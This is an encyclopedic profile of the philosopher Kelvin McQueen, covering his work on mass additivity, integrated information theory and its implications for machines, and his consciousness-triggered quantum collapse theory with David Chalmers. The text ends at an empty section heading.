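# Kelvin McQueen: philosopher of physics and mind

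## Who is Kelvin McQueen, and what problems does he work on?

Kelvin McQueen is a philosopher of physics and of mind at Chapman University in Orange, California. Most of his work is about how to interpret quantum mechanics, the physical theory of very small things. Much of the rest is about consciousness, especially integrated information theory (IIT), a proposed mathematical account of which physical systems are conscious and how conscious they are. In his best-known paper, he and the philosopher David Chalmers develop a theory in which consciousness causes a physical change that quantum mechanics has never adequately explained.

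### Career

McQueen took a bachelor's and a master's degree at the University of Otago in New Zealand, then a doctorate at the Australian National University. His Chapman University staff profile, *Dr. Kelvin McQueen*, gives the master's degree as a Master of Philosophy in one place and an M.A. in another. Chalmers supervised his doctoral thesis on reductive explanation, which means explaining one thing wholly in terms of more basic things. By April 2016 McQueen was a postdoctoral fellow in physics at Tel Aviv University, according to The Science of Consciousness' *PL 7* (2016), the programme for a talk he gave in Arizona. By 2020 he had moved to a philosophy post at Chapman, where he is now an Associate Professor and an affiliate of the Institute for Quantum Studies. The biography on his staff profile still calls him an "Assistant Professor", presumably because it wasn't updated after a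 promotion.

Several of his early papers are pure philosophy. Tel Aviv University lists a 2013 paper with Edward Elliott and Clas Weber defending a theory of meaning that Chalmers had developed, and a chapter with Mark Colyvan and John Cusbert on mathematical explanation. His later collaborators come mostly from physics and neuroscience. He and Lev Vaidman, a physicist at Tel Aviv, defended the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He worked with the physicist Mordecai Waegell to reformulate Bell's theorem, a result about whether nature can be free of influences at a distance. He and the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya used IIT to say when parts make up a whole. He has also worked with Emily Adlam, a colleague at Chapman, on whether a wholly quantum system could be an agent.

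McQueen's work with the physicist Markus Müller, of the Institute for Quantum Optics and Quantum Information in Vienna, began with a disagreement. In 2020 the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds research on basic questions in physics, gave them $31,728 for an "adversarial collaboration", a joint project between people who hold opposing views. The Voice of Wilkinson's *Studying Consciousness and the Quantum*, a post on a Chapman college blog, describes their disagreement. McQueen defended a kind of dualism in which both physical and mental processes are fundamental, while Müller defended a kind of idealism in which a structural notion of mind or self is basic and the external world emerges from it. Müller holds that quantum states represent what an agent is likely to record in future. Their common ground was information theory. They planned a week's workshop at Chapman, two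 weeks of joint work there and in Vienna, and a paper. In 2026 they published a paper with the physicist Ian Durham on whether a conscious state could be in a quantum superposition.

McQueen also leads a much larger project with three other Chapman faculty members, Adlam and the physicists Andrew Jordan and Matt Leifer. It has $2.43 million from the John Templeton Foundation. Chapman University's *JTF SoCal Quantum Foundations Hub* lists the project's themes as the nature of the quantum state, the role of past and future boundary conditions, and agency in quantum observers. The hub held a workshop in March 2025, where Durham spoke, and a conference that December.

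### Why masses add, and why it matters

McQueen began his thesis, *A priori entailment and the metaphysics of science*, by arguing that anyone who knew all the fundamental truths about the world could deduce every other truth a priori (by reasoning alone). The deduction need not rely on definitions. For example, someone who knows the position of every dot on a page can work out that the dots form a circle without having a definition of "circle". McQueen concluded that a complete reductive explanation must allow us to deduce the thing explained from the facts that explain it.

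His main test case was the principle of mass additivity: to find how much mass a composite thing has, one adds up the masses of the elementary particles in it. This sounds like arithmetic. It is in fact a claim about nature, true in Newton's mechanics and false in Einstein's special relativity. In relativity the mass *M* of a system depends on its total energy *E* and total momentum *p*:

*M*²*c*⁴ = *E*² − *p*²*c*²

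where *c* is the speed of light. For a single photon, a particle of light, *E* equals *pc*, so the right-hand side is zero and the photon has no mass. Now let two photons of equal energy fly apart in opposite directions. Their energies add up, but their momenta point opposite ways and cancel. With *p* at zero and *E* at twice the energy of one photon, the pair has a mass of *E*/*c*², although neither member has any. When an electron meets its antiparticle at rest and the two annihilate, each of the resulting photons carries 511 thousand electronvolts of energy, and the mass of the photon pair is exactly that of the two particles that vanished. Two photons flying side by side in the same direction, on the other hand, have no mass together.

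(One can define a quantity that does add up in relativity, the so-called relativistic mass. Its value depends on how the observer is moving, and McQueen sides with Einstein and most physicists today in dropping it.)

So if masses add in Newton's world, something must explain why. McQueen (2015), in *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment*, starts from the explanation in a standard textbook by Tom Kibble and Frank Berkshire. Take three particles that interact only with one another. By Newton's second law the force on each is its mass times its acceleration. By the third law the forces come in equal and opposite pairs, so when we add up all the forces they cancel:

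*m*₁*a*₁ + *m*₂*a*₂ + *m*₃*a*₃ = 0

If particles 2 and 3 stick rigidly together, they share one acceleration, and *m*₁*a*₁ = −(*m*₂ + *m*₃)*a*₂. The pair therefore responds to the push from particle 1 as a single body of mass *m*₂ + *m*₃ would. Since inertial mass is resistance to acceleration, the pair's mass is *m*₂ + *m*₃.

The parts of real objects do not move rigidly. They jiggle, so their accelerations differ, and the deduction needs some way to define the acceleration of the whole. In 1966 the physicist Norman Feather answered that it is the acceleration of the centre of mass, which makes the masses add exactly. McQueen objects that Feather only stipulated this. The laws for particles do not imply that a scattered object is located at a single point. The reason for preferring the centre of mass to, say, the average position of the parts is that it makes Newton's second law work for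 the whole, but this already presupposes that masses add, so the deduction is circular.

McQueen's own solution treats the acceleration of the whole as indeterminate within limits. If the parts accelerate in the same direction at slightly different rates, any value between those rates is an acceptable precise value for the whole. He then borrows the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a word refers to the most "natural" of the candidates that fit its use, meaning the one most like a fundamental property. Fundamental masses are precise, so "mass" should refer to whichever precise number best measures the object's resistance to acceleration.

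Suppose two particles of 2 and 3 kilograms accelerate at 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second squared, so the total force on them is 5.3 newtons. If the pair's mass is 5 kilograms, its acceleration is 1.06, which is admissible. If the mass were 6 kilograms, the pair would accelerate more slowly than either particle, and if it were 4, faster than both. McQueen rules out such values and concludes that the sum is the most accurate measure. That conclusion needs more support, because any mass between about 4.8 and 5.3 kilograms matches some admissible acceleration in this example, and the mass that comes closest across the whole range is nearer 5.05 than 5. McQueen could probably repair the argument, because 5 is the only value that always has a match, however the two particles move. But that repair relies on the pair's behaviour over many possible motions, and McQueen's argument considers one motion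 at a time.

This matters for a family of theories on which explaining something reductively means deducing it. One of these theories descends from the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. Its modern defenders admit that scientists rarely deduce exactly what they set out to explain, and require only a deduction of something strongly analogous. Existing explanations of mass additivity don't meet even this requirement. Kibble and Berkshire deduce a result about rigid bodies that is too narrow to count as a close analogue of the general principle, while Feather gives the general principle without deducing it. McQueen argues that his rebuilt explanation still fits the Nagelian theory, as well as the a priori entailment theory of his thesis. But Nagelians would have to accept that an explanation in elementary physics needs some fairly philosophical machinery.

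### From mass to the hard problem

Chalmers had used the same link between reduction and deduction to argue that consciousness is not reducible to physics. He holds that we can conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experience. If so, the existence of experience does not follow a priori from the physical facts, and physics therefore cannot reductively explain it. The claim that we can conceive of such a world draws on what Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness. Physics describes structure, function and change over time. A complete account of the brain in those terms would explain how it sorts signals and produces speech, but would seem to leave open why there is anything it is like to be the person with that brain.

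McQueen accepts the link between reduction and deduction, and thinks that the case of mass supports it. He attacks the first step with a parody. Several philosophers of mind, including Chalmers, had treated it as a priori that masses add. Someone with that conviction could conceive of all the microphysical facts obtaining without any non-additive mass, and conclude by the same reasoning that non-additive mass is irreducible to physics. In a relativistic world that conclusion is false. People had the intuition about mass before they fully knew the physics, which showed it was wrong by supplying a better candidate for what "mass" refers to. Perhaps the intuition about consciousness would also turn out to be wrong if we knew more physics. McQueen claims only that Chalmers's argument is inconclusive.

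Chalmers could reply that the surprise about mass concerned how one measurable quantity combines, and that more physics of the same kind settled it. The non-additive quantity still resists acceleration, as we expect mass to do. The hard problem is that experience does not seem to be a matter of structure and function at all, so it is difficult to see how more structure and function would help. McQueen admits that one might wonder how the trumping could happen in this case, but answers that before relativity one might have wondered the same about mass. His answer is a reason to be cautious about the intuition, but it hardly shows that the intuition is as fragile as the one about mass.

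### The measurement problem

McQueen turned to quantum mechanics in the last chapter of the thesis and has mostly worked on it since. In *Prof. Kelvin McQueen (Philosophy)*, a notice for students looking for a project, McQueen describes the question of interpretation as whether the theory can give a consistent description of reality at all.

Quantum mechanics describes the state of a system with a mathematical object called the wave function. For a particle that could be in either of two boxes, the wave function assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each box, say 0.6 to the left and 0.8 to the right. The particle is then in a superposition, a state that combines the alternatives without settling on one. When someone looks, they find the particle in one box. By the Born rule, the chance of each result is the square of its amplitude, which gives 36% for left and 64% for right.

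Between measurements, the wave function changes deterministically, according to the Schrödinger equation. The equation is also linear, which means that each part of a superposition evolves as it would if the other part were absent. Suppose a detector has a pointer that swings left if the particle is in the left box and right if it is in the right box. If the detector measures the superposed particle, the equation predicts a new superposition, with amplitude 0.6 for "particle left, pointer left" and 0.8 for "particle right, pointer right". If a person then reads the pointer, the person becomes part of the superposition too. Yet nobody has ever seen a pointer in such a state. The measurement problem is to explain why measurements have single definite results when the basic equation predicts superpositions.

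Textbooks deal with it by adding a second rule. When a measurement occurs, the wave function collapses from the superposition to one of the alternatives, with probabilities given by the Born rule. This works very well in practice but is unsatisfactory as fundamental physics, because it makes one law hold except during measurements and does not specify which physical processes are measurements. According to the abstract of McQueen's 2023 chapter *Zeno Goes to Copenhagen* on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, many people reject the textbook view mainly because the word "measurement" is "too imprecise" for a fundamental theory.

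One response is to deny that collapse ever happens and accept that every result occurs, each in its own world. Another is to write collapse into the equation as a physical process that needs no measurement to trigger it. Theories that do this, called dynamical collapse theories, typically multiply the wave function at random moments by a narrow bell curve, which concentrates it around one alternative. But a bell curve never reaches zero, so the other alternatives survive with tiny amplitudes, and it is far from clear that the superposition has gone. McQueen wrote a 2015 paper about these "tails". In his thesis he had been harsher, arguing that dynamical collapse theories cannot explain the existence of ordinary objects and are therefore empirically false. Somewhat surprisingly, he later built a collapse theory with Chalmers.

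### Integrated information

That theory needs a precise, physical account of consciousness, which it takes from IIT, introduced by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2004. Tononi starts with features that he takes every experience to have, such as unity, and asks what a physical system would have to be like to have them. He concludes that consciousness is a certain kind of causal organisation, in which the parts of a system affect one another in a way that gives the whole causal powers that the parts lack separately.

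Φ (phi) is IIT's measure of how much of this a system has, and therefore how conscious it is. Roughly, one measures how strongly the system's present state constrains its past and future states, then divides the system in two where doing so weakens that constraint least. Φ is the amount of constraint lost. A digital camera's sensor takes in a great deal of information through millions of light-sensitive elements, but no element affects any other, so dividing the sensor anywhere loses nothing and its Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any network in which signals travel only from input to output. A system whose parts feed back on one another can have a Φ above zero, and according to IIT it may then have some consciousness, even if it is very simple and nothing like a brain. IIT also assigns each conscious system a mathematical structure meant to capture which experience it is having.

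Tononi's theory is controversial, and McQueen has been among its critics, but it would naturally appeal to someone who works on the measurement problem. A fundamental law cannot reasonably be stated in terms of "measurement" or "observer", but it could be stated in terms of Φ, a number that one can in principle calculate from a system's physical organisation.

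## What does he accept and reject in integrated information theory, and what follows for machines?

### From experience to Φ

The features that Tononi finds in every experience are IIT's axioms, and he thinks anyone can verify them by introspection. He and his colleagues match each axiom with a postulate, a requirement that a physical system must meet in order to be conscious. McQueen (2019), in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, sets out five pairs:

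| | Axiom: every experience | Postulate: a conscious system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic existence | exists for its subject, whatever is going on outside | has causal power over itself |
| Composition | has many aspects, such as a colour and a shape | has parts with causal power within it |
| Information | is the one it is by differing from others | is in a state that narrows down its past and future states |
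| Integration | is a unified whole | does this as a whole, beyond what its separate parts do |
| Exclusion | has definite contents and flows at a definite speed | has more Φ than any system that overlaps it |

The current version of the theory, IIT 4.0, has six axioms. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) lists the bare existence of experience separately from its existence for itself.

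The feedback dyad is one of the simplest systems that meets the postulates. It has two elements, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0), and they swap states at every step. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A must be off and B on. The pair has four possible states, but its present state allows only one of them to come next, so the present state carries log₂4 − log₂1 = 2 bits of information about the pair's future.

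Now consider A without knowing anything about B. A's next state will be whatever B's state is now, so the fact that A is on tells us nothing about whether A will be on next. A alone carries no information about its own future, and neither does B. The information in the whole, less the information in the parts, is therefore:

Φ(AB) = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2

The sum for the past is the same. This calculation uses IIT 2.0, an early version. The introduction to *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2026) gives the dyad's Φ as 1 in IIT 3.0 and 4 in IIT 4.0. A later passage gives 2 for IIT 3.0, but this seems to be a slip, since *When do parts form wholes?* (McQueen and Tsuchiya, 2023) also gives 1. In all three versions, the dyad is conscious to some degree.

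Exclusion comes in when systems overlap. If a second dyad, CD, sits beside the first but isn't connected to it, the four elements together carry 4 bits. The two dyads account for 2 each, so the foursome has a Φ of zero and there are two tiny minds instead of one. McQueen uses this as a model of patients whose surgeons have cut the connections between the brain's hemispheres. On the usual reading, one mind becomes two. IIT's explanation is that the whole brain had the most Φ before the operation, and each hemisphere has more than the whole afterwards. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has far more neurons than the cerebrum but seems to contribute little to consciousness. IIT explains this by the fact that its neurons interact much less.

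### What McQueen keeps

McQueen values these explanations but rejects much of the philosophy around them. In *Interpretation-Neutral Integrated Information Theory*, McQueen (2018) distinguishes the theory from its "orthodox interpretation", which combines the axiomatic method with panpsychism. Under the axiomatic method, the axioms justify the theory and have authority over it. Panpsychism here is the view that consciousness is fundamental, intrinsic and pervasive. He rejects both and compares the situation with quantum mechanics, whose formalism also has rival interpretations.

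His complaints about the axioms are clearest in the illusionist paper. The axioms rest on introspection, which is not very reliable. People tend to think that their vision is blurred only at the outer edges, but they can discover otherwise by staring straight ahead, moving a playing card slowly in from the side and trying to name it. The postulates also don't obviously follow from the axioms. According to the information axiom, an experience of red rules out an experience of green *now*, whereas the corresponding postulate is about ruling out *past and future* states of a system. Finally, nobody has shown that five axioms are enough. If they imply that two elements swapping states are conscious, one may well suspect that something is missing.

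McQueen would reverse the order of justification. He would start with external evidence, such as the contrast between the cerebrum and the cerebellum, which suggests that consciousness correlates with some kind of complexity. Reflection on experience would then help us choose a measure, and experiments would test it. This approach keeps the mathematics and the hypothesis that Φ and its associated structures correlate with consciousness. A physicalist can accept that hypothesis because it leaves open what consciousness is. McQueen names three physicalist positions that fit it. The phenomenal concepts strategy attributes the apparent gap between mind and matter to the peculiar way we think about our own experiences. Representationalism explains experience in terms of how a mind represents things. Illusionism holds that consciousness seems to have special non-physical qualities but does not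 have them.

McQueen argues against panpsychism by citing critics who say Φ is the wrong sort of quantity to be fundamental. Some measures of it change with the choice of coordinates, it may lack a unique value for some systems, and it does not apply to the continuous fields that the best physical theories describe. These problems do not matter if Φ is an ordinary high-level property of brains. Others have since questioned the panpsychist reading too, including Negro (2022) in *Emergentist Integrated Information Theory*. Barrett and colleagues disagree. They say that IIT does not assume panpsychism but does imply an unusual form of it, in which conscious systems, most of them tiny, fill all of space without overlapping. On their account, an atom in your brain is always part of a conscious system, though it is not conscious by itself.

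By giving up the axioms, McQueen loses the main reason for preferring Φ to the many other measures of complexity that one could invent, so he has to rely on experiments to choose between them. But as Barrett and colleagues point out, nobody has ever computed Φ for a real physical system. The best experimental evidence comes from a proxy, the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking rest, as IIT predicts, but other theories of consciousness can arguably explain that as well.

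### The conscious grid

Some very simple objects have a very high Φ. An XOR gate is a circuit element that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A flat square grid of *N* XOR gates, each connected to its neighbours, has a Φ of about √*N*. McQueen uses an estimate of one billion for the Φ of the human cerebrum, so the theory implies that a grid of a billion billion gates would be as conscious as a person, and a larger grid would be more conscious. The figure for the cerebrum is a guess, but a large enough grid would exceed any figure, because √*N* grows without limit.

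The objection comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had in mind more intricate networks called expanders. Tononi replied that even a plain grid would be conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson credits him with the courage to follow his theory wherever it leads, but notes that the same gates in a single line would have only a tiny Φ, however many there were. Aaronson objects that IIT calls the wrong things conscious. He does not blame it for failing to solve the hard problem, because he considers that too much to ask of any scientific theory, as he explains in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*.

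McQueen argues that the grid makes the hard problem worse. Physicalists often say that we can conceive of zombies, physical duplicates of ourselves without experience, only because we know so little about the brain. In the same way, seventeenth-century thinkers could not see how matter could be alive until biology explained it. But ignorance cannot explain why we can conceive of a grid with no experience, McQueen argues, because we already know everything relevant about it: what each gate does, how the gates connect and why Φ is so high.

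Defenders of IIT can't really answer that we lack the right concepts, as the ancient Greeks could not understand how heat could be motion because they lacked the concept of kinetic energy. They claim that integrated information *is* the right concept. A better reply is the phenomenal concepts strategy, which predicts that zombies will remain conceivable however much we learn. Someone who adopts this strategy can reject the link between explanation and deduction, on which McQueen's argument again relies.

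Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch reply that the hard problem looks insoluble only if we begin with the brain, and that IIT begins with experience. McQueen agrees that starting from experience is a good way to discover a theory, but he says that we must still justify the theory by showing how its physical description makes the presence of experience intelligible.

In a more recent defence, Barrett and colleagues consider a grid whose gates are all inactive. The grid stays in one state, so its experience never changes, and according to IIT its structure corresponds to an experience of empty space and nothing else. They conclude that its consciousness is minimal despite its enormous Φ. This makes the result less absurd, but only by denying that Φ measures how much consciousness there is in any ordinary sense, although IIT's founders said it did. It also doesn't answer McQueen's version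 of the problem, since he needs only the claim that the grid has *some* experience.

### An illusionist version

McQueen suggests combining IIT with the philosopher Keith Frankish's version of illusionism. Illusionists hold that introspection misrepresents certain physical properties of our brain states as "phenomenal", meaning that there is something it is like to have them. On this view, we are in effect zombies who are convinced that we are not. Illusionists have to explain why we seem to have phenomenal properties, but not how matter produces them.

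McQueen turns each axiom into a claim about how introspection represents our states, for example as unified, whether or not they are. He keeps the five postulates as requirements for having the sort of state that introspection misrepresents. The grid has many such states but cannot introspect them, so it is under no illusion and there is nothing it is like to be the grid. The same is true of the dyad.

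Illusionists also gain an explanation of how we could have acquired the concept of phenomenal properties if none exist. People could invent witches because they had already met women, broomsticks and pointy hats, but phenomenal properties seem to belong to a category with no members. On McQueen's account, the concept is partly accurate. Our brain states do have the integrated structure that we seem to find in them, but we mistakenly add other features, such as being outside space.

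He also derives the prediction that the higher the Φ of the state someone introspects, the more strongly that person should feel that consciousness cannot be physical. He admits that it would be hard to separate this feeling from theories the person already holds. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether consciousness is physical, and differences in their Φ probably explain little of that disagreement.

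The bigger worry is that our ability to introspect, rather than Φ, now separates us from the grid. An animal without that ability would be in the same position as the grid, which many people would find no easier to accept than a conscious grid. McQueen leaves open whether either IIT or illusionism is on the right track, so the paper is best read as an exploration.

### Two images, one experience

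McQueen has also looked for a way to test IIT. The brain often supplies parts of a scene for which the eye sends no signal. For example, each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, yet we don't see a hole there. Hopkins and McQueen (2021), in *Filled/non-filled pairs*, build on illusions that work in a similar way. In one, a ring of petals points towards a centre that looks brighter than the background, although the two are equally bright. They make a second image by adding a disc that really is slightly brighter, which they expect to block the illusion. With the right brightness, the two images look identical, but the brain fills in the extra brightness in the first, while in the second it is on the page. They offer 17 such pairs, including one in which a coloured outline seems to tint the area inside it.

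Filling-in appears to rely more on feedback, in which higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. When people see an illusory triangle, activity appears in the deep layers of the primary visual cortex, where feedback arrives. In monkeys, the response to real edges begins after about 70 milliseconds and the response to a filled-in figure after about 100. More feedback generally means more Φ, so the filled image should produce more Φ than its partner. But IIT implies that identical experiences have the same Φ.

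The evidence is preliminary, as Hopkins and McQueen say. In what they call a "modest experiment", they used standard matching procedures to adjust the added brightness or colour for each viewer. The results support the claim that the pairs can look alike. But the experiment was behavioural, the evidence about feedback comes from earlier brain studies that did not use these pairs, and nobody has measured Φ for either image.

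Hopkins and McQueen suggest several ways to defend IIT. The two experiences might differ in ways that introspection cannot detect, though this fits poorly with a theory that starts from introspection. The extra feedback might be unconscious, in which case some neighbouring process must have even more Φ. Or the non-filled image might produce just as much Φ with less feedback, since IIT 3.0 gives a non-zero Φ even to some one-way networks whose inputs and outputs overlap. They answer this last suggestion by noting that the *pattern* of integrated information would still differ, and according to IIT, different patterns are different experiences.

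A further reply seems stronger. Φ depends on what the parts of a system would do in states they are not in, so connections count even when they are inactive. The same brain, with the same connections, views both images. Φ can still vary with the brain's state, but greater feedback activity does not by itself show that Φ is higher. For the challenge to refute the theory, someone would have to show that the difference in activity changes Φ.

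### When parts make a whole

McQueen and Tsuchiya have applied Φ to the old philosophical question of when several things make up a further thing, a use that does not require Φ to measure consciousness. Some philosophers answer "never", so that only particles without parts exist, and others answer "always", so that a coffee mug and the King of England together make up an object. Most people would like something in between, but it is hard to find a rule that is both precise and believable. If parts have to touch, there are no water molecules, because the atoms in them are about 96 picometres apart. If parts only have to be fastened together, two people who become paralysed while shaking hands turn into a new object.

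McQueen and Tsuchiya propose that things make up a whole when they have more Φ than anything that overlaps them. IIT 3.0 also has a related measure, small φ, of how much a group of elements contributes to such a whole. They add a second clause, that anything with a non-zero φ also exists, as a part. Without this clause, a brain would contain partless particles but no neurons or molecules.

Their rule gives some sensible results. Students in a classroom respond to one another, but far less than the neurons in each student's brain do, so the students exist and no class exists over and above them. A flock of starlings doesn't exist as a single object either, because each bird adjusts to only about seven neighbours, whereas a neuron in a typical mammalian brain exchanges signals with 1,000 to 10,000 others. Whether forests exist is an open question, because trees exchange nutrients and warnings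 through underground fungi. Tables probably don't exist, though their molecules may. McQueen and Tsuchiya accept this because they hold that to exist is to have causal powers, and a table has hardly any over itself. In everyday speech, it is still correct to say "there is a table in the room", because there are particles arranged like a table.

A rule that implies there are no tables has little support from common sense, so the case for it rests on its precision. But McQueen and Tsuchiya concede that IIT 3.0 gives exact answers only for networks of discrete units whose next state depends solely on their present state. Real objects are not obviously like that, and extending the mathematics to them is still a work in progress.

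### What IIT implies for computers

IIT's reliance on physical causes also affects how it applies to machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the integration that matters must be "physical, not merely functional". A program therefore has no Φ, though the computer running it may have some, depending on how its components affect one another. Two machines could run the same program and give the same answers while only one was conscious. If an ordinary computer simulated a brain neuron by neuron, the simulated connections would not be physical connections between parts of the machine, so the simulation need not have anything like the brain's Φ. A neuromorphic chip, whose physical circuits imitate networks of neurons, would be a more promising candidate for consciousness.

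It follows that intelligent behaviour, including fluent talk about one's feelings, is poor evidence of consciousness in a machine. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection to IIT that Hopkins and McQueen discuss. In principle one can "unfold" any network with feedback into a larger one whose signals travel only forwards, without changing what it does. The original has a Φ above zero, while the unfolded copy normally has a Φ of zero. No behavioural experiment could tell the two apart, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or impossible to test by experiment.

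The dispute over IIT's scientific standing became public in 2023, when more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reports that they feared the theory's effects on clinical and ethical questions, and that some of IIT's own critics thought the letter badly argued. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, renewed the charge in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), arguing that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his collaborators have applied the theory to AI, most directly in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025).

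Barrett and colleagues are more sympathetic to IIT than the letter's signatories, but their criticism affects any verdict about machines. Finding a system's Φ requires comparing every way of dividing it into units, down to single particles, and the formula breaks down whenever the future of those units depends on their past as well as their present. A digital chip suits the mathematics better than a brain does, since it has discrete elements that update in steps. Even so, confident claims that today's computers are not conscious rest on reasoning about simplified circuits, and nobody has done the full calculation for a real machine. To ease fears that IIT would imply moral rights for too many systems, Barrett and colleagues suggest using the term "proto-consciousness" for the simplest cases.

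McQueen's illusionist version of the theory would require a different test. He mentions Chalmers's proposal to build computer models that talk about consciousness as people do, to find out what produces such talk. In McQueen's version, the talk would not be enough, because the machine would need both high-Φ states and a mechanism that misrepresented them.

He comes closest to discussing a conscious machine in his paper with Tsuchiya. They think the internet could in theory become more integrated than a human brain, though its users might not want anything so hard to control. They expect that people would still exist as parts of it. But by IIT's exclusion postulate, a part of a conscious whole is not itself conscious, so if Φ measures consciousness, we would lose consciousness when the internet became conscious.

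These remarks are about what IIT would imply, and they do not commit McQueen to a view on whether current AI systems are conscious or on AI safety and governance. In his October 2025 talk on quantum theories of consciousness for the Essentia Foundation (2025), he presented IIT as a way to make those theories precise.

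## Could consciousness collapse the wave function?

### An old suggestion

According to the textbook rule, measurement collapses the wave function. But a measurement is a chain of events: a particle affects a detector, the detector sends light to someone's eye, and the eye sends signals to the brain. The rule doesn't specify where in the chain the collapse happens. The mathematician John von Neumann, who gave the rule its classic statement in 1932, thought one could draw the line between observer and observed almost anywhere. In 1939, Fritz London and Edmond Bauer gave the observer's consciousness an essential role.

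The physicist Eugene Wigner argued for the idea in 1961 with a thought experiment. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle in a superposition while Wigner waits outside. If the Schrödinger equation applies to the friend, the friend ends up in a superposition of seeing one result and seeing the other. Wigner found this absurd because it would leave his friend in "a state of suspended animation", and concluded that conscious beings do not obey the usual linear equation.

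Most physicists ignored or disliked the suggestion. The philosopher David Albert complained that it was not even a theory, because Wigner never said exactly which things are conscious. IIT at least offers an exact answer, though it may not be the right one. The other common complaint is that the idea requires dualism. Chalmers and McQueen (2021) disagree in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, a 2022 Oxford University Press chapter. They reply that a materialist could identify consciousness with a physical property, such as having Φ above some threshold, and write that property into the law of collapse.

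They also defend the dualist version. Physicists reject collapse by consciousness because it is dualistic, while philosophers reject dualism mainly because physics seems to leave no role for a non-physical mind. Collapsing the wave function would give it a role, so neither objection works against the two views taken together. This is not yet a reason to believe the theory. Its main attraction is that it offers an answer to the question of what consciousness does to matter. McQueen introduces the subject to general readers in *Does Consciousness Cause Quantum Collapse?* by pointing out that this question is as puzzling as the more usual one of how matter produces consciousness.

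### Why consciousness cannot simply refuse superposition

The project began with a bolder theory, which Chalmers and McQueen set out in a 2013 draft, *Triggered Collapse Models of Quantum Mechanics*. They suppose that some special property can never be in a superposition. Whenever it would enter one under the Schrödinger equation, the wave function collapses instead. Their toy example is a rare kind of particle whose position is always definite, so that anything that interacts with it in the right way becomes definite too. Such a property must be rare enough that no experiment has already found it in a superposition, but common enough to be present whenever someone observes a result. Consciousness seems to meet both conditions. The draft also raises a worry about the quantum Zeno effect, with their note to themselves, "Figure this out!"

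In the quantum Zeno effect, continual measurement freezes a system. Quantum mechanics represents two distinct states, such as "unconscious" and "conscious", as arrows at right angles. Under the Schrödinger equation, the system's arrow turns smoothly from one to the other, passing through superpositions on the way. Suppose the turn takes one second and the wave function collapses at regular intervals. With ten collapses, the arrow turns only 9 degrees before the first, so the chance of collapsing back to "unconscious" is cos² 9°, or about 97.6%. Each time that happens, the turn starts again from the beginning. The chance of it happening all ten times is about 78%. With a hundred collapses, the chance of returning to "unconscious" every time is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the collapses become continuous.

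A property that can never be superposed is in effect under continuous measurement, so it can never begin to change. If consciousness were such a property, nobody could wake from a nap, and consciousness could never have appeared in the universe. An outside influence could not start the change either, because the system would first have to enter a superposition of being affected and unaffected.

By 2016 McQueen and Chalmers had accepted that this was fatal. In *Applying mathematical theories of consciousness to quantum collapse theories* (2016), they propose instead that superpositions of consciousness can occur but are unstable. This makes the first conscious creature possible. The universe repeatedly collapses back to unconsciousness until an unlikely collapse produces consciousness.

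This repair weakens the original case for the theory. Wigner brought in consciousness because he thought a superposed mind was absurd, but under the repaired theory everyone may be in slight superpositions of experiences most of the time. It is hard to say what that would be like. It would differ from double vision, because someone with double vision reports seeing two objects, whereas a superposed person would report seeing one object in one place or the other. Chalmers and McQueen lean towards saying it is a further kind of experience, which we can neither introspect nor report, and they admit this is a significant drawback.

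Consciousness also has a smaller role than one might have hoped. Collapses follow the Born rule, so consciousness selects among outcomes at random and makes intelligent behaviour no more likely than any other trigger would. A world without experience, in which the physical correlate of consciousness caused the collapses, would look exactly the same. Chalmers and McQueen accept most of this, but answer that in our world consciousness would still be the cause.

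### How the collapse works

For an unstable superposition, they turn to continuous spontaneous localisation (CSL), a collapse theory by the physicist Philip Pearle. Pearle compares collapse to a gambling game. For the particle from earlier, which has a 36% chance of being in the left box and a 64% chance of being in the right, one gambler starts with $36 and another with $64. The gamblers bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one runs out of money. The first wins 36% of the time and the second 64%. In CSL, the squared amplitudes in a superposition fluctuate in the same way, which yields the Born rule.

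The general equation for theories of this kind is:

d*ψ* = [−*iH* d*t* + √*λ* (*A* − ⟨*A*⟩) d*W* − (*λ*/2)(*A* − ⟨*A*⟩)² d*t*] *ψ*

Here *ψ* is the wave function, and the first term in the brackets is the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. *A* is the collapse operator, which assigns a number, called an eigenvalue, to each state that the system can collapse towards. ⟨*A*⟩ is the average of those numbers in the present state, d*W* is random noise, and *λ* sets the overall speed of collapse. If the system is already in one of the states it can collapse towards, *A* − ⟨*A*⟩ is zero and the last two terms vanish. If it is in a superposition of two such states, with eigenvalues *x* and *y*, the interference between them fades at the rate (*λ*/2)(*x* − *y*)². A superposition therefore collapses quickly if the eigenvalues are very different, but can last a long time if they are similar.

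In CSL the favoured states are those in which matter has a definite distribution in space. Chalmers and McQueen replace them with states in which consciousness is definite. A particle, the detector, the eye and much of the brain can then stay superposed until the superposition reaches the physical basis of consciousness. When its state collapses, everything correlated with it also becomes definite.

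The speed has to fall within limits. If the collapse is too fast, the Zeno effect returns, and if it is too slow, people remain in large superpositions of experiences. Collapses also tend to add energy to a system, which sets another limit. Chalmers and McQueen leave open whether any choice of values satisfies all these limits.

### Which experience, or how much?

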